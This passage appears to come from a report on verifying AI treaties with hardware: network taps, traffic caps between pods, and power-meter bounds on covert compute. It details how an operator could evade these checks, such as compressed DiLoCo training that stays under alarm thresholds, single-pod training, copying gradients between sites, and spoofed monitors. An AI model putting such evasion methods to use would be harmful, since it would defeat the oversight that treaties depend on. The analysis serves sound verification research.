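There are also ways to reduce the prover's freedom without exact replay. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when several tokens are plausible, the server should choose by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Cankaya and colleagues propose letting the warden choose the token. The chips would send it the scores of about 50 candidates, and the warden would add a little noise and return its choice. They estimate this would take microseconds per token, compared with about 30 milliseconds to calculate the scores. The noise would have to be large enough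 to outweigh the rounding errors without making the answers worse, and nobody has tested whether this works.

Cankaya tested only inference. Training is harder to reproduce because it adds steps that often use atomic operations, such as calculating gradients and combining them across chips. He argues that reproducible alternatives exist and that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and errors easier to find. His evidence is again DeepSeek's report, so this may not hold for other developers.

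A verifier would have more reason to insist on exact results for training than for inference, because a saved model can hide much more data than an answer can. A 1 TB model has about 500 billion weights at 16 bits each. If the replay tolerated a difference of one bit per weight, a single exported copy could hide about 62 GB, enough for another model with about 125 billion weights at 4 bits each.

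## What changes when taps are placed inside the data center?

Outside taps and exact replays limit what a prover can send out of a data center, but the chips can still do covert work if the results are small or stay inside. Taps on internal links can expose some of this work, because a computation that uses many chips has to move data between them. Each time the taps move further inward, they can expose smaller covert workloads, but there are more links to monitor, and those links are faster.

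### From the whole cluster to a single chip

Taps around the whole cluster record prompts, answers, files and administrative commands. Cankaya estimates the cost of hashing all of this for 200,000 chips. He starts with 600 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) of customer traffic and multiplies it by 100, because he has no data on the other traffic. Hashing the resulting 60,000 Gbit/s would require about 150 configurable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. That is just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost. The figure covers only materials. Guards and the additional processors in the gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the same links would add to it, but ten times the amount would still be only 0.1%.

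A perimeter around each pod also exposes covert workloads that need several pods if no untapped link connects the pods, so the verifier would have to disconnect inference pods from one another or tap the compute network between them. Activations and the KV cache stay inside the pod, so the tap mainly records tokens, file loads and control messages such as job schedules. The prover could no longer secretly generate training examples in one pod and send them to another. An ordinary 10 Gbit/s link is more than enough for a pod's customer traffic, and even a 1 TB model would load over it in about 13 minutes. A data center of 200,000 chips would need about 780 such perimeters. The verifier would still see only the inputs and outputs of covert work that fits into one pod.

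If the pods load their files over a separate storage network, the verifier has to tap that too. Storage taps would expose an unapproved model on the data center's disks, or a training run that saves its progress there, but they would miss extra use of an approved model already in the chips' memory.

Taps between the racks of a pod record some of the tensors that a tap at the pod's edge misses. They could expose a training run within a single pod. They could also expose an approved model answering an undeclared question, because the KV cache would not match any declared prompt. Cankaya expects this to be the lowest practical level for taps in most data centers.

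One obstacle is that a passive splitter sends perhaps 5 or 10% of a link's light to the tap, and the rest must still be strong enough for the receiver. Cankaya calculates that this works for single-mode fiber, which operators typically use between pods. Many links within a pod use cheaper multimode fiber, where a splitter works only if it takes 5% of the light and the cable runs directly between devices, without the usual patch panels. Even then, he doesn't expect the tap's share of the light to be strong enough to read. Splitters are also harder to use in Google's pods, which send light in both directions through the same fiber and have optical switches that already use up much of the spare signal strength. Measurements from Meta show that signal strength varies widely between links, so a splitter that works on average could still make the weakest links fail, and a brief interruption of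 one link can disrupt an entire training run.

Taps between servers would expose any workload that needs more than one server. Baker and colleagues estimate traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second and consider it easier to tap than traffic between chips, because the equipment is more modular and its specifications are more open. But copper often connects the servers in a rack, as in Nvidia's NVL72 system, where it joins 72 chips into one unit. A modified switch could copy some of the traffic without delaying it, while a signal repeater in the cable would add about 60 billionths of a second or more at each step.

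Taps on individual chips would leave the least hidden, but Baker and colleagues consider them very difficult to install. The connections to memory and to other chips carry terabytes per second. Manufacturers package the memory with the chip, and Nvidia's links between chips are proprietary. The verifier would therefore need redesigned hardware and would lose the main advantage of taps, which is that they can be added to existing data centers.

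Baker and colleagues also sketch how a verifier would use samples from taps on chips or servers. The samples would include kernels, the small programs that chips run. The verifier would rerun some kernels on secured chips to confirm that they do what the prover claims. It would then have to show that the cluster ran only the declared code, either by working out what traffic that code should produce or by trying to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, so even a verifier with excellent records might be unable to tell whether the cluster also ran undeclared code.

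Encryption could also make the taps' records unreadable. Most frontier AI computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks, according to Cankaya, but Nvidia is moving toward encrypting them. Encryption is manageable if the operator holds the keys, as with outside traffic. But some secure hardware hides the keys even from the operator. The parties would then have to switch off that protection or find a way to decrypt the traffic at the tap.

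### Why training needs a different boundary

Large training runs can't stay within a single pod's perimeter, because tens or even hundreds of pods have to combine their gradients after each step. Cankaya assumes that a pod of 256 chips has 256 links to other pods, each carrying 400 Gbit/s in each direction. At full speed, these links would together carry about 205 Tbit/s counting both directions, more than 250,000 times the pod's customer traffic.

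In his system overview, Cankaya lets the verifier choose between a perimeter around the whole training cluster and taps on the compute and storage networks. The larger perimeter is much cheaper to monitor, but it lets thousands of chips exchange data unobserved. This may be acceptable if a treaty permits training there and the verifier only wants to control what leaves the cluster. If the treaty restricts what the prover may train, the verifier needs evidence from inside the cluster.

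Perimeter size is negotiable, so a site could also have different perimeters for different work. Each inference pod could have its own, while a declared training cluster shared a large one. The prover would then have a reason to declare more training than it needs, because doing so would give it a larger unmonitored interior. At a site where the treaty bans training, the verifier could instead disconnect the pods or cap the data rate between them.

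Taps on the compute network also have to be passive, because a gateway that re-times packets would slow down training, in which chips constantly wait for one another. The prover could therefore still hide data in the timing and headers of internal traffic.

### Sampling internal links at random

At 100 GB per second, a tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. Cankaya proposes recording only a random sample. Splitters on all 256 links would send some of the light to an optical circuit switch, which physically connects one fiber at a time to a recording device. The prover can't predict which link the switch will select, or when.

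Cankaya assumes a sample of 0.01%, or about 20 Gbit/s per pod. That is 5% of what a single link can carry in one direction, so one configurable chip should handle it. The prover labels each transfer with the job, tensor type, layer and training step, and the verifier uses the label to rerun that part of the declared workload and compare the result with the sample. A false label doesn't help the prover, because a gradient depends on both the model's weights and the training data, so a different computation would almost certainly produce different numbers.

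Hashes alone may not be enough here. The prover can't store 205 Tbit/s of original data in case the verifier challenges a hash, and a regenerated tensor matches its hash only if every bit is the same. Cankaya suggests the taps could store the sampled tensors themselves. A device the verifier may have built would then hold some of the prover's secrets, so it would need much stronger protection than a tap that only sends out hashes.

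Random sampling is good at detecting work that continuously moves data across the tapped links. A covert training run that exchanged gradients for days would appear in the sample many times, and a single mismatch could expose it. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could also join segments of different training runs and present them as one. The mismatch would exist only where the segments meet, so a few random reruns would probably miss it. The samples make this deception harder because the invented history would also have to be consistent with tensors recorded during the actual run.

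Sampling is poor at detecting brief transfers. If a covert question causes a single short transfer between two racks, a 0.01% sample has about a one in 10,000 chance of including it. If a military planner asked one such question a day for a year, the chance that any of the transfers would be sampled is less than 4%. If an influence campaign made 30,000 such transfers, the chance that at least one would be sampled is 95%, though the verifier would still have to check the right sample. Sampling can't detect work that stays below the level of the taps, because none of its traffic reaches them.

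### What internal taps would cost

Cankaya bases his estimates for internal taps on a price of $12 million per pod, which includes the pod's share of the building. For storage, he assumes that taps shared among several pods need to process only about 12% of the network's maximum traffic, because most links are idle most of the time. This requires the prover not to run all its storage links at full speed at once. The table gives his estimates for materials, with dollar amounts calculated from his component prices or percentages.

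| Position of the taps | Main components | Materials | Share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside links | 150 processors, 300 transceivers | $885,000 for 200,000 chips | Just under 0.01% |
| Storage network with suitable fiber | 3–6 processors and 64 receivers per pod | $35,000–60,000 per pod | 0.3–0.5% |
| Compute links between pods | 256 splitters, an optical switch and a processor per pod | $25,000 per pod | 0.2% |
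| Compute links within pods, with new transceivers | The same, plus up to 512 transceivers per pod | Up to $180,000 per pod | Up to 1.5% |

Cankaya's storage estimate is inconsistent. He gives 0.6 to 0.75% in an appendix for a network that already has suitable fiber, but his component prices add up to the 0.3 to 0.5% in the main text. The higher range fits a network that also needs new transceivers, which would add about $40,000 per pod.

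The supply of optical switches may be a bigger problem than price. Cankaya cites an estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100s, enough for 58,600 pods. Each pod would need a switch, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production in 2029 at just over 50,000. His own total of 390,600 switches fits the 100 million chips expected by 2027, not the 15 million he says he uses. He would therefore start with outside taps because of the limited supply, add storage taps over several months to a year, and introduce compute taps over several years unless the matter was urgent.

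### A training run that crosses no tap

Suppose that a prover wants to train a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of text, using a single pod of 256 H100 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² operations.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its maximum, the pod can complete the run in about five and a half days. At 16 bytes per weight, the model, its gradients and the other values needed for training take up 128 GB of the pod's roughly 20 TB of chip memory. The text takes up 2 TB, which fits on the servers' own disks, and the finished model is 16 GB.

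If the text was already on those disks before the verifier installed the taps, the prover would only need to send in a short command, or could schedule the run in advance. The next table shows what taps at different positions would record.

| Position of the taps | Evidence of the run |
|---|---|
| Outside links | A short command, or nothing |
| The pod's frontend link | The same, plus fewer tokens than usual from the pod |
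| Storage network | Nothing, if the prover uses the servers' own disks |
| Compute links between pods | Nothing |
| Compute links between servers | About 250,000 TB of gradients, of which a 0.01% sample would contain 25 TB |

The last row assumes that the model processes 4 million tokens per step and that the 32 servers combine their gradients by passing them around in a ring. Each server then sends about 31 GB in each of 250,000 steps, so even a very sparse sample of this traffic would contain plenty of evidence.

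The prover could avoid these taps too by using a single server with eight chips. The run would then take about six months, or five weeks if it used a fifth of the text. The missing tokens are a clue in both cases, but the prover could declare the chips idle or under repair. Checking that claim requires evidence about what the chips themselves were doing.

Baker and colleagues would not count this run as large-scale, since it falls far short of thousands of chips for several months. However, by the same calculation, a pod of 9,000 chips at the same speed could finish a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B in about four months, and Google's pods can be that large. Cankaya also thinks that a planned Nvidia rack with 576 chips could train a frontier model alone. To finish the Llama run in four months, each chip in that rack would have to be about 16 times as fast as assumed here, so his claim seems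 doubtful for the largest models. Still, copper-connected racks are getting larger, so internal optical taps will miss more over time.

### Training across several data centers

An operator could also spread a training run across several data centers. The gradients would then have to leave each building, and the verifier couldn't be sure they went only to declared chips. A reader commenting on Cankaya's overview proposed monitoring every participating data center and requiring the hashes of data leaving one to match the hashes of data entering another.

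The volume of data would be large but perhaps manageable. If each site first combined its own gradients, it would have to send about as much as a single pod. Scher and Thiergart estimated this at 131 GB per second for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 1 Tbit/s. Three of Cankaya's 400 Gbit/s hashing devices could process that. Storing the original data would take about 11,000 TB a day, but comparing hashes doesn't require the originals.

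Matching hashes would show that the data arrived unchanged. If the taps covered every outside link, they would also reveal any additional data that either site received. But neither the hashes nor the taps would show whether someone had copied the data on the way. An operator could put a splitter in the fiber between the sites and send the same gradients to an undeclared data center, and the hashes at both ends would still match. If the undeclared site had the starting weights and the training software, it could apply the same updates and end up with the finished model. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the operator has the keys.

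Cankaya replied that the links between data centers would be hard to secure and that the amount of data would be extreme. If the parties insisted on allowing such training, he would require each site to account for all its incoming and outgoing traffic and would sample the links at random. Sampling would reduce the amount of data but would not reveal a copy made between the sites either.

He doesn't consider this an immediate dealbreaker, because he expects new data centers to be large enough for pretraining at a single site. That may be true for operators who comply, but a prover who wanted to cheat might spread training across many small sites because the links between them are hard to secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that doing so loses little efficiency. An agreement could require each large run to stay at one site, but the operator would still have to send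 the finished model to the data centers that serve customers, and could copy it during the transfer. Cankaya would begin by verifying inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

### What prototypes have shown

Taps have long been used outside AI. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which used 60 devices to capture and timestamp trading traffic, and commercial devices of this kind can process up to 400 Gbit/s. These systems show that complete, fast recording is possible even when the monitored traders have reasons to hide what they do. But unlike the exchange, which controls its own network, a verifier in an AI data center would be tapping a network that the suspected party controls.

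The closest AI equivalent is an H200 pilot that combines taps with the Token-DiFR output check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no measurements from the taps. The same post describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, which has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team decides what to test there and publishes the results, including failures, which should make the evidence more credible than a builder's own demonstration.

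The choice of what to hash affects the rest of the system. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a hashing device behind a tap and compares several options, from hashing entire packets to hashing only their payloads. The prover would need packet headers to reproduce a hash of the entire packet, but operators don't usually keep them, and Cankaya estimates that storing them as well would roughly triple the storage required. He reports that custom networking software can recreate packets bit for bit, but the work behind this claim was still unpublished.

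*Fides*, an open-source project, has built a software version of a packet-hashing tap for inference. Software can test how the parts of a protocol fit together, but not whether a fiber link still works after a splitter diverts some of its light. The project also reports that, of the 17 engineering tasks that taps and recomputation require, Amodo graded four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a more finished Amodo prototype from 2026, but it limits the data rate between servers instead of recording the traffic.

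Amodo is also investigating whether passive splitters work at the speeds of current AI networks. Cankaya says the answer will determine whether verifiers can deploy taps on the storage and compute networks quickly and at a realistic cost, or should concentrate on the outside links.

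## Can a cap on traffic between servers rule out covert training?

An interconnect limit caps the data rate between groups of AI chips, called pods. The cap leaves room for prompts and answers but is far too low for the gradients that pods normally exchange during training. Nobody has to read the traffic, so the verifier avoids both the large amount of equipment needed to tap fast internal links and the work of interpreting the recorded data. A cap doesn't show whether a model is approved, so it is useful for a treaty that restricts training but not for one that restricts how models are used.

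### Where the cap sits

The idea goes back to the Fixed Set, which Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it, each chip in a pod can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in that pod. Security hardware disables the chips if someone alters their firmware or connects another chip. This makes it hard to replace chips that fail, as some always do in a large cluster.

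O'Gara and colleagues also describe a cap that a regulator could adjust later, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with only a limited number of others. The chips might enforce the limit by encrypting everything they send, so that a chip without the right key couldn't use the data. Both designs probably require changes to the chips, and a few compromised devices could defeat either one by passing combined gradients between pods that should be separate.

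Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the network so that it would work with existing hardware. In their example, a pod's 128 chips keep their fast internal links. A physical switch sets the pod's outside connection either to a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or to 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), which is 125 kilobytes (KB) per second. Cameras and random inspections confirm the setting. They estimated that this system would take less than two years to develop. The cap has to surround the whole pod because a large model needs fast links between the pod's servers even for inference.

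### Why gradients need so much more room than answers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the gap with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Training produces one gradient per weight, and at 2 bytes each these add up to

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 terabytes (TB).

In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives about this much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is 134 gigabytes (GB) per second in each direction. For inference, they assume a unit of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at 2 bytes per token:

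72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 megabytes (MB) per second.

Training therefore needs about 93,000 times as much bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B give a higher ratio, 1.5 million, mainly because they assumed that each chip processes far fewer tokens.

Faster chips and larger pods tend to narrow the gap between inference and training traffic, which could make a cap less effective over time. Token traffic grows with the speed and number of chips in a pod, whereas gradient traffic depends on model size and the time per step. At 10,000 tokens per second per chip, a 256-chip pod would need about 5 MB per second for inference.

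### What the July 2026 experiment measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers connected by a 100 Gbit/s link. Each server had two Nvidia A100 chips and ran a program that counted the data the server sent and received, reporting the totals every 15 seconds. The researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

The forbidden workloads fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps, along with a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. In the permitted workloads, Llama 2 70B answered questions, Stable Diffusion XL generated images and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos.

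They also tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each server trains its own copy of the model, and the servers average their changes after many steps (500 in this test) instead of combining gradients after every step.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 GB per second |
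| DiLoCo training | None most of the time, with bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Text inference | About 10 KB per second |
| Image inference | Up to 700 KB per second |
| Video inference | Under 1 MB per second, with long pauses between bursts |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used these measurements to set one alarm for traffic above 1 MB per second and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts still set off an alarm. Loading a model for permitted inference would also set one off, unless the verifier made an exception.

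The thresholds might not suit a busy commercial service. The researchers estimate that a fully used 72-chip unit would reach 1.44 MB per second, which exceeds the 1 MB threshold. An image service running at its peak rate of 700 KB per second for an hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let the prover negotiate a higher limit if its inference needs one, but that would leave more room for covert training.

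The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training and simple inference look very different. It is weaker evidence for the threshold, which the researchers chose by looking at graphs of the same runs. The text model also ran on a single server, whereas commercial services often spread a model across many. In the ordinary training runs, the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients, which made the contrast larger than it had to be.

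The DiLoCo result is less reassuring than it looks. Sending 10 TB at 2 GB per second takes about 83 minutes. If the DiLoCo run took equally long, it averaged 20 MB per second. Other researchers had already compressed such exchanges by a factor of about 150, which would have reduced this run's average to 0.13 MB per second, or about 0.5 GB per hour. That is below both thresholds. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with this compression against the alarm, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own attempt as naive.

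### An alarm and an enforced cap

An enforced cap slows the training down even if no one is monitoring the traffic, whereas an alarm lets the training continue until someone responds. The cap also doesn't depend on how often traffic readings are taken, while an alarm that checks every 15 seconds can miss a short burst.

The experiment tested an alarm rather than a cap on traffic. A cap of 1 MB per second would have prevented the DiLoCo bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin state that such a cap would keep the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but this claim rests on calculation, since the experiment did not test it.

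The monitor also ran on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin think it would be trivial for an average developer to make it report false numbers. It counted traffic only on the main network card and on the connections inside each server, so it would have missed traffic on a separate management network. Such a monitor may be good enough for a company that wants to reassure its own government. For a treaty, the limiter has to be outside the prover's control, like Scher and Thiergart's physical switch. Amodo's prototype moves in this direction by limiting traffic with DPUs, network cards with their own processors. Inspectors would still have to make sure no other cable or radio link connects the pods.

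With a cap, unlike a tap, all the traffic can stay encrypted, so the prover has much less reason to fear that the verifier will steal its secrets.

### How long one exchange takes

At 1 MB per second, the gradients of an 8-billion-weight model, about 16 GB, take 4.4 hours to cross the boundary. The 400 training steps in the experiment would have taken at least 74 days instead of an hour or two. For the 671-billion-weight model, a single exchange would take 15.5 days, so a pod could complete only 23 ordinary training steps in a year. Large training runs need many thousands. If the prover uses ordinary methods, the cap rules out any serious training run that spans several pods.

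The cap would also slow honest operators, who would need 15.5 days to load the 671-billion-weight model into a pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest switching to the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. But a 400 Gbit/s link could carry a full set of gradients for this model in 27 seconds, so even a brief switch would allow an exchange.

One solution is to open the fast connection only for incoming data. Loading a model doesn't require large transfers out of the pod, whereas in training across pods, each pod has to send out its changes to the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest storing the weights on a server that the verifier trusts and checking them there before they enter the pod.

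### Training with fewer and smaller exchanges

A prover can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often and by compressing them, and the savings multiply. Scher and Thiergart assumed a hundredfold reduction from each, which lowered the traffic needed to train Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB per second to about 13 MB per second. They proposed the 125 KB cap because it would slow even this reduced-traffic training by a factor of about 100.

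The table applies the same reasoning to a model with 671 billion weights and 10-second steps. It assumes that the chips keep computing while they exchange data, and it ignores any loss in training quality.

| How the pods exchange updates | Rate needed per pod | Slowdown at 1 MB/s | Slowdown at 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 134 GB/s | 134,000 times | 1.1 million times |
| Every 500 steps | 268 MB/s | 268 times | 2,100 times |
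| Every 100 steps, compressed 100 times | 13 MB/s | 13 times | 107 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 150 times | 1.8 MB/s | 1.8 times | 14 times |

Training as described in the last row would need 1.8 MB per second, compared with 1.44 MB per second for a busy 72-chip inference unit. The ratio of training to inference traffic falls from 93,000 to about 1.2, which removes most of the gap on which the method depends.

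How slow is slow enough? Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth attempting. A run that takes too long loses to one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money. The limit in years is

*T* = 1/(*g*H + *g*S + *g*I),

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, *T* is about 4.5 months. If a treaty reduced yearly growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, *T* would rise to 740 days. A successful treaty would therefore make slow cheating more worthwhile. A run that normally takes three months could be slowed by a factor of eight and still finish within that time. In the last row of the table, the 1 MB cap would not prevent such a run, but the 125 KB cap would stretch it to about three and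 a half years.

It is uncertain whether anyone can train this way at such a scale. According to Scher and Thiergart, the original DiLoCo work matched ordinary training with exchanges every 500 steps, but the model had only 150 million weights. At 1.1 billion weights, other researchers found that performance fell slightly with exchanges every 125 steps and fell further with exchanges every 500.

More recent work has reduced the traffic further. Rahman describes Streaming DiLoCo (2025), which exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues. This spreads the traffic out, so an alarm can't rely on the bursts that exposed DiLoCo in the experiment. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets the groups of chips work at different speeds and continue when some of them fail. The largest run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B (2026), trained a model with 72.7 billion weights. It compressed its updates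 by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model is nearly 500 times the size of the one in the original DiLoCo test, but about a ninth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

Splitting the model itself across pods is less promising for the prover, because each pod would hold some of the layers and have to pass on its activations for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that with 5,000 activations per token at 16 bits each, a cap of 125 KB per second would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama 3.1 405B. With the same compression and a cap of 1 MB per second, it would still be about 260 times slower.

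### What Rahman's simulator adds

Rahman built a simulator for a related problem, in which a developer avoids registration by spreading a training run over many small sites connected by the internet, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips. The simulator subtracts the computation wasted through infrequent exchanges, compression and the averaging of model copies that have diverged. Averaging usually wastes the most, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computation useful in the simulated runs.

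The next table shows the cheapest hardware that would, within about two years, reach the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold.

| Bandwidth per site | Number of sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

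The last row is 1.25 MB per second, close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's threshold. Reducing bandwidth from 100 to 10 Mbit/s makes the hardware about 90 times more expensive, which suggests that a cap in this range would be a serious obstacle. But a capped pod of 128 or 256 chips has far more memory and computing power than Rahman's sites. The prover would need fewer copies of the model and waste less computation on averaging them, so the cost would probably be lower than in the table.

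Rahman rejects bandwidth caps as a countermeasure because a developer can easily buy a faster internet connection and no regulator can audit every broadband customer. These reasons apply to hidden sites, but not to a declared data center, where inspectors can check the cables. His results also depend on large extrapolations. He fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments that used at most 16 copies of a model with at most 16 billion weights, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies.

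This evidence favors Scher and Thiergart's lower cap of 125 KB per second. At 1 MB per second, the verifier would have to hope that low-communication methods work poorly with very large models. The lower cap leaves more margin, but it would give a modern 72-chip unit only about a twelfth of the bandwidth it needs for uncompressed tokens. The prover could compress the text. At 1 bit per token, which Scher and Thiergart think is achievable, the unit would need only 90 KB per second. Image and video services would need separate pods with a higher cap and closer supervision.

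### Training that stays inside one pod

No cap restricts training that stays within one pod. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, a pod of 256 H100 chips performs 10²⁴ operations in 113 days. A draft agreement that Scher and other researchers proposed in 2025 would ban all pretraining above that amount. The agreement's limit for fine-tuning is lower, at 10²³ operations, which the pod could reach in 11 days. In about a year, the pod could match the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based. A training run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's would take almost 12 years.

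A perfect cap would therefore rule out only training runs that are too large for a single pod, so the verifier would also have to limit pod size. To keep 10²⁴ operations out of reach for 740 days, a pod could have no more than 39 H100 chips. That is enough to hold the 671-billion-weight model for inference, but well below the 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart consider efficient. The limit would have to apply to computing power rather than the number of chips, because by Rahman's figures, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips already has almost two-thirds of the computing power of a 256-chip H100 pod.

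### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is harder to exclude than pretraining because most of the work is generating attempts, which are text and so fit under a cap designed for text. The cap does limit how often the pods generating them can receive new weights. Sending a complete 1 TB model to a pod at 1 MB per second would take almost 12 days, which is probably too slow for most reinforcement learning.

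If the prover uses LoRA and trains only a small fraction of the weights, this restriction largely disappears. A 1 GB update would take 17 minutes to send at 1 MB per second, or a little over two hours at 125 KB per second. A declared inference service could plausibly hide this much traffic, especially if its chips were not fully busy.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their mechanism may not work against either method, and they tested neither. They ask whether reinforcement learning under a cap could significantly improve capability. Rahman didn't answer this with his simulator, because he modeled only pretraining, which he considers the hardest phase for an evader to distribute. A cap also wouldn't slow most of the work if developers came to spend most of their computation generating training examples.

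A cap therefore works much better for enforcing a ban on large pretraining runs than a ban on improving existing models. To enforce a ban on improving existing models, a verifier would need to check what the chips inside each pod are computing, or replay enough of the declared inference to show that it left no computing time for other workloads.

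## Can power readings and memory checks reveal work that taps miss?

Taps on the outside links miss hidden work whose results are small or stay in the building, and a traffic cap doesn't restrict work inside a single pod. But all computation uses electricity, memory and chip time, and a verifier can try to measure each of these. Some methods detect a type of work, usually training. Others only put an upper limit on how much hidden work of any type could have run. The difference matters most for covert inference, because it produces much the same readings on most sensors as the prover's declared inference.

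### How much computation can a power reading hide?

A meter on the supply cable records how much energy the chips used. The verifier cannot calculate from this reading alone how many operations ran, because operations vary in how much energy they use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain this problem and derive a formula for the maximum amount of hidden computation that a reading leaves possible.

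Suppose a chip performs *D* declared operations, each costing *d* units of energy, and *H* hidden operations, each costing *c*. It also uses some energy *O* for overhead, such as the power it draws when idle. The meter records the total:

*E* = *d* × *D* + *c* × *H* + *O*.

The verifier knows *E* and *D* but only a range for the other values. To avoid accusing an honest prover, it can raise an alarm only if *E* is higher than the declared work could have used at the highest plausible *d* and *O*. A cheating prover keeps both as low as possible and spends the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is

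*H* = [(*d*max − *d*min) × *D* + (*O*max − *O*min)] / *c*min.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the true limit is the smaller of the two. Kimpson and colleagues call the result β, the number of hidden operations divided by the most operations the chip could have performed in the declared number format.

They measured the ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats, and by a factor of 1.9 depending on which numbers the chip multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for example, uses less energy because fewer transistors switch. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has already confirmed, by replay or another method, that the declared work ran in 16-bit format. That leaves a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per declared operation. The least energy a hidden operation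 used was 0.51 picojoules, in 8-bit format. The overhead was uncertain by 41 watts.

The prover can hide the most when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations per second. The uncertainty about the declared work's energy is then 0.42 × 312 × 1.09, or about 143 watts. Adding the overhead leaves 184 watts unaccounted for, enough for 361 trillion hidden operations per second, so β = 361/312 = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

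This calculation gives the prover every advantage, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the alarm level. This puts the real limit for a meter alone between 41% and 116%, and even the lower figure is far too high to enforce a treaty.

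More information about the workloads lowers the bound, as the next table shows. Each row includes the conditions above it.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work uses, from rerunning it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
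| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can currently measure. Voltage changes with clock speed, which could change the energy per operation by an estimated factor of 1.5. Without that measurement, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock signal, but nobody has tested this for verification. The work also has to be rerun on similar AI chips, because replaying answers on ordinary server processors, as Cankaya proposes, would confirm the output but not how much energy the original computation used.

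The third row is more reasonable than it may appear. The hidden operations that use the least energy in the first two rows multiply zeros, which is useless to a cheater. Operations in a real 8-bit model layer use five times as much energy. But the researchers measured only two versions of one such layer, and they don't claim that all useful work uses this much.

Even a share of 0.059, if it applied across a data center with 200,000 A100 chips, would let the prover hide the full capacity of 11,800 of them. Over 90 days, that would be about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 29 times the pretraining limit in the draft agreement that Scher and others proposed. Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for a whole building, where the prover can choose how to divide its work among the chips. They also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter. A meter outside the chip would include power conversion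 losses and cooling, which would make the bound looser.

The bound does have one advantage over most methods in this section, because it covers covert inference as well as covert training.

### Can a building's power use reveal training?

A meter can also record how power use changes from moment to moment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a pattern typical of training on many chips. The chips all compute at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power, usually about once a second, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A busy inference service has no such rhythm because requests constantly join and leave.

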